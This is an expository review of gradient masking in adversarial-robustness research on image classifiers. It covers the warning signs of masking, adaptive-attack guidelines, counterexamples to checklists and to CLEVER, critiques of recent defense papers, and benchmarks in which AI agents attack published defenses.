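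Another sign of masking is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the gradient or training a substitute model. If Square Attack or a transferred example succeeds where PGD failed, then adversarial examples existed that PGD didn't find. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported results that showed this sign.

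Average success rates can hide this problem. Suppose PGD and Square Attack each fool a network on 30% of the test images. If these are the same images, robust accuracy is at most 70%. If the two sets don't overlap, it is at most 40%, and PGD has missed half of the known adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as correct only if every attack on it fails.

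The auditors also looked at attacks with no limit on the size of the change. These should always succeed, but the white-box attack in Defense-GAN's original evaluation did not. Robustness can be impossible even when the change is limited. If each pixel can change by 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For handwritten digits, the median straight-line distance to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9, so any claim that a defense resists larger changes must be wrong.

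The remaining sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. The auditors suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget. Random search is normally a very poor attack. In the 100-pixel example, 100,000 random attempts would have about a one in ten million chance of success. If it succeeds where PGD fails, something is wrong with PGD or with the gradients it follows.

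The same calculation shows why the absence of these signs doesn't rule out masking. Random search would find nothing on the 100-pixel classifier, yet anyone can compute an adversarial example for it by hand. A sign means that the measurement is too high, because of either masking or a badly configured attack, but if no sign appears, the attacks may all have missed the same adversarial examples. The auditors wrote that every masked defense they knew of showed at least one of the four signs, but warned that the list might not cover every case.

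### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues turned these signs into routine checks in their guidelines and added many others. But they mainly demand an adaptive attack, in which the evaluator works out why existing attacks fail on a particular defense and then builds one that avoids the problem. They see no justification for testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. They also consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient, because researchers tuned those settings on older defenses.

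One check is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises noticeably, the attack was still making progress when it stopped. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the guidelines cite a case that needed a million. They also warn against testing an adversarially trained network only with the attack used in training.

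Other checks disable parts of the defense. If a defense is random, the evaluator can fix one random draw and attack the resulting ordinary network. If the attack still fails, it is faulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used the same idea to look for the cause of a jagged loss surface. Turning off the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a large local minimum, so randomness explained only part of the masking. An evaluator can also remove the defense's protective parts and attack what remains. If the remaining model still looks robust, a component that was assumed to be harmless is interfering with the attack.

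Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack on models that are known to be broken, or that the evaluator has broken on purpose. The test with planted adversarial examples, described earlier for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, is a precise version of this check.

For attacks that don't use the model's gradients, the guidelines suggest SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from its values at randomly changed copies of the image. They also suggest an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it along the decision boundary toward the original. Label-only attacks are slow, but a defense is less likely to block them by accident. Both kinds of attack often fail on randomized models, so their failure is weak evidence that such a model is robust.

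Carlini and colleagues describe the checklist in their guidelines as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defenses would satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails at least one. The researchers ask readers not to follow the list mechanically, but many papers have done so.

### A masked defense that passes the checklist

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, looked for a defense that shows none of the signs but still masks its gradients. They used a checklist of five: the four from the audit, and a success rate that does not rise when the budget does. Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense combined with adversarial training whose designers had reported that it showed none of the five. It adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs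 of its layers:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η

Here vᵢ is the original value, η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the values around it, and αᵢ is a strength that the network learns during training.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, at a budget of 4/255. They attacked the networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD, then repeated the PGD attack with gradients averaged over 25 noise draws. The table shows the results, in percentages, for three of their five versions of the defense.

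| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | 50.94 | – |
| Noise in weights, one strength per layer | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise in weights, one strength per weight | 79.76 | 72.42 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| Noise in layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08 | 67.32 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to add four to twelve points of robust accuracy, but when the attack averages gradients, every noisy network does worse than the one without noise. The other two versions give the same result, as do all five at a budget of 2/255. Adding noise to DeiT-S, a different type of network, also lowers its robustness by one or two points when the attack averages over five draws.

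The checklist does not detect masking caused by noise because most of its checks compare attacks with each other, and noise weakens every attack while leaving their expected order unchanged. Noise makes the gradient less accurate for both FGSM and PGD, so PGD still beats FGSM. It also disturbs black-box attacks that compare scores, so those remain weaker than PGD.

The noise may also have weakened the adversarial training. The noisy networks had higher clean accuracy and lower true robustness, as we would expect if the attacks used in training had become less effective. The remaining robust accuracy probably came from adversarial training rather than the noise.

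Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but acknowledge that this would not catch every case. For example, averaging gradients was not enough to break stochastic activation pruning.

### Scores without attacks

Because failed attacks prove so little, an evaluator might try to measure robustness without them. CLEVER, a score proposed in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. It measures the gradient at many random points near the image and uses the results to estimate the steepest nearby slope, known as the local Lipschitz constant. If the model's top class leads by a margin m, and that lead changes no faster than a slope S, the model's answer cannot change within a distance of m/S.

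The 100-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.2, and its absolute weights sum to 10, so changing every pixel by one unit can change the score by at most 10. The nearest adversarial example is therefore 0.2/10 = 0.02 away. An attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, because there may be a closer adversarial example than the one it found. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which CLEVER was meant to estimate.

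Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that masking defeats this method too. The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

The function ceil rounds up to the next whole number, so with c = 255 it rounds each pixel up to one of the brightness levels in a normal digital photograph. The network works almost exactly as before. But the rounding function is flat between its steps, so the slope is zero at almost every randomly chosen point. CLEVER would therefore estimate S as zero, which would imply that no change to the input, however large, could change the model's answer.

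CLEVER applies only to functions whose slope is limited, and a staircase has sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The function then meets CLEVER's conditions, but a random point is unlikely to land on a ramp, and shortening the ramps makes this arbitrarily unlikely. The true steepest slope becomes very large while CLEVER's estimate of it stays at zero. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound cannot be treated as a bound.

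Ordinary numerical rounding can have the same effect. A saturated network has a zero gradient wherever CLEVER samples it, and CLEVER does not detect that its assumptions no longer hold, so a good score could mean either that the network is robust or that the calculation has failed.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that saturation in the final step does not affect CLEVER, because CLEVER uses logits. It adds that sampling many points makes CLEVER likely to escape a small masked region around the image. The point about logits is sound, because multiplying them all by 1000 does not change the ratio of margin to slope. But the paper concedes that layers without a derivative, such as bit-depth reduction, remain a concern. Random sampling can also miss the rare steep regions that an attacker would look for.

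*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. It criticizes checklists because they don't show how masking changes the loss surface, and proposes a measure of masking comparable to the use of validation accuracy to gauge overfitting. Such a measure would suit defenses that combine masking with some real protection, but it would still need testing on masked models with known adversarial examples.

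### Recent claims that masking is absent

Recent papers most often argue that a model's gradients are not masked by showing that attacks that don't use them did worse than attacks that do. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers that compare each input with stored training examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one of them, which the paper describes as "confirming there is no gradient masking". But SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 random directions, or 32 for some models. Images in these datasets have 784 pixels, so an estimate from 16 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. With estimates this poor, SPSA could do worse than PGD even if masking had weakened PGD considerably. The result on the remaining classifier is more informative, because SPSA beat PGD there despite being a weak attack.

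The malware study mentioned earlier concludes from similar results that its robustness is genuine. Its defense includes bit-depth reduction, which has no usable derivative, so testing it with a closely adapted attack matters more here than finding the usual ordering of attack results. The black-box attacks also stopped after a few thousand queries on average, so their low success rates could come from the defense or from the small number of queries.

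*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports three checks on a module that it adds to image classifiers. Accuracy falls with more attack steps and with a larger budget, and Square Attack is weaker than each of the other three attacks in AutoAttack. These checks are better than a single comparison and make severe masking less likely, but none of them tests whether an attack designed for the module would be more effective. Such an attack erased the whole apparent gain from MeanSparse, another module added to a finished network.

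A single paper can also contain evidence both for and against masking. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Square Attack had the weak result discussed earlier, and accuracy fell steadily as PGD became stronger, reaching 76.10% after 100 steps. But the paper also reports that examples transferred from a separate ResNet-50 left lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, which is one of the audit's warning signs. The transfer result should count for more than the two favorable ones, because finding a warning sign is reliable evidence of masking, while not finding one doesn't rule it out.

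In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) examined the gradients of their defense, which places small random filters, trained to have conflicting gradients, in front of an ImageNet classifier. The gradient had a median length of 1.67, so it had neither vanished nor exploded. They also nudged images in random directions and compared the measured slope of the loss with the slope predicted by the gradient. The two typically differed by 0.005 to 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative.

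That difference is small in absolute terms, but it is as large as the slope being checked. An input to this classifier has about 150,000 values, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With a gradient of length 1.67, the slope along such a direction would typically be about 1.67/√150,000, or 0.004. Even perfect agreement would show only that the local slope was calculated correctly. The network with logits multiplied by 1000 would pass this check, because its gradient is zero and small nudges leave its loss unchanged.

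Guesmi and Shafique also plotted a smooth loss surface around an image. The plot extends 3/255 along each of two random unit vectors. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 4/255 can move the image about 6 units, so the plot covers less than 0.3% of that distance. Most loss surfaces would look smooth at that scale.

Adding the terms that make gradients conflict raised the defended ResNet-v2's accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients from 3.70% to 53.78%. As with *DIGN*, which builds on this method, the filters may share fewer adversarial examples, or averaged gradients may only have become worse at finding them. VMI, a PGD variant that reduces noise in the gradient, lowered accuracy on the same network to 53.44% without taking the defense into account. Since VMI did about as well as the attack that accounts for the defense, that attack probably needs improvement, although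 it was clearly better than VMI on the other three networks. An obvious next test would be to run VMI against the complete defense.

A stronger attack can lower accuracy less than a weaker one for reasons other than masking. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a spiking network that locates objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy by 92.0%, while a stronger attack with 100 steps lowered it by 89.4%. They argue against masking partly because examples transferred from other detectors had little effect. However, their attack tried to lower the detector's confidence so that it would report fewer objects, and the stronger attack did this far better, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with 29.0% for the 10-step attack. Evaluators should therefore compare attacks on the quantity the attacks are trying to change. In this case, masking could have hidden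 little further weakness, because the detector lost about nine tenths of its accuracy under both attacks.

### Automated evaluation

AutoAttack made standard tests easy to run, but it is a fixed set of attacks that isn't adapted to any one defense. Talluri ranks the belief that such a set is enough as the field's riskiest assumption, citing an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. Talluri's program, Auto-ART, screens a network for masking and then chooses attacks based on the result.

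The screening is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92% on 12 configurations with known masking, but used the same 12 to choose the detection threshold. The main signal shares the name FOSC with a measure that Li and colleagues used for TRADES, but Talluri's formula is just the average length of the gradient, with values above 0.1 counting as suspicious. A fully saturated network would score zero and look safe. It would also score zero on a second signal, which measures how much the gradient changes under noise. Only a gap between white-box and black-box results could reveal the masking, but the program needs two signals to raise an alarm. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, it flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, which may have had steeper losses rather than masked gradients.

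AI agents can go further, because they can read a paper and write an attack for that particular defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. An agent receives the description and code of an image-classifier defense and must produce adversarial examples against it. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defenses from a self-study course. These use ideas from published defenses but have much cleaner code.

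In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did almost equally well on the exercises, breaking 79% and 75%, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. The newer model's advantage was therefore mainly in dealing with messy research code. Human evaluators have had the same difficulty, and the 2018 auditors spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

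These scores date from mid-2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since, so current ones would probably do better. Some of the defenses already had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, but in the preprint's experiments, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success. A successful attack in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the original defense is broken, because the researchers may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

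This task suits automation because a program can easily verify a successful attack by confirming that the model misclassifies the altered image and that no pixel has changed by more than the budget allows. That check would have caught the error in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where some changes were ten times too large. No comparable check exists for a failed attack, whether a person or an agent wrote it.
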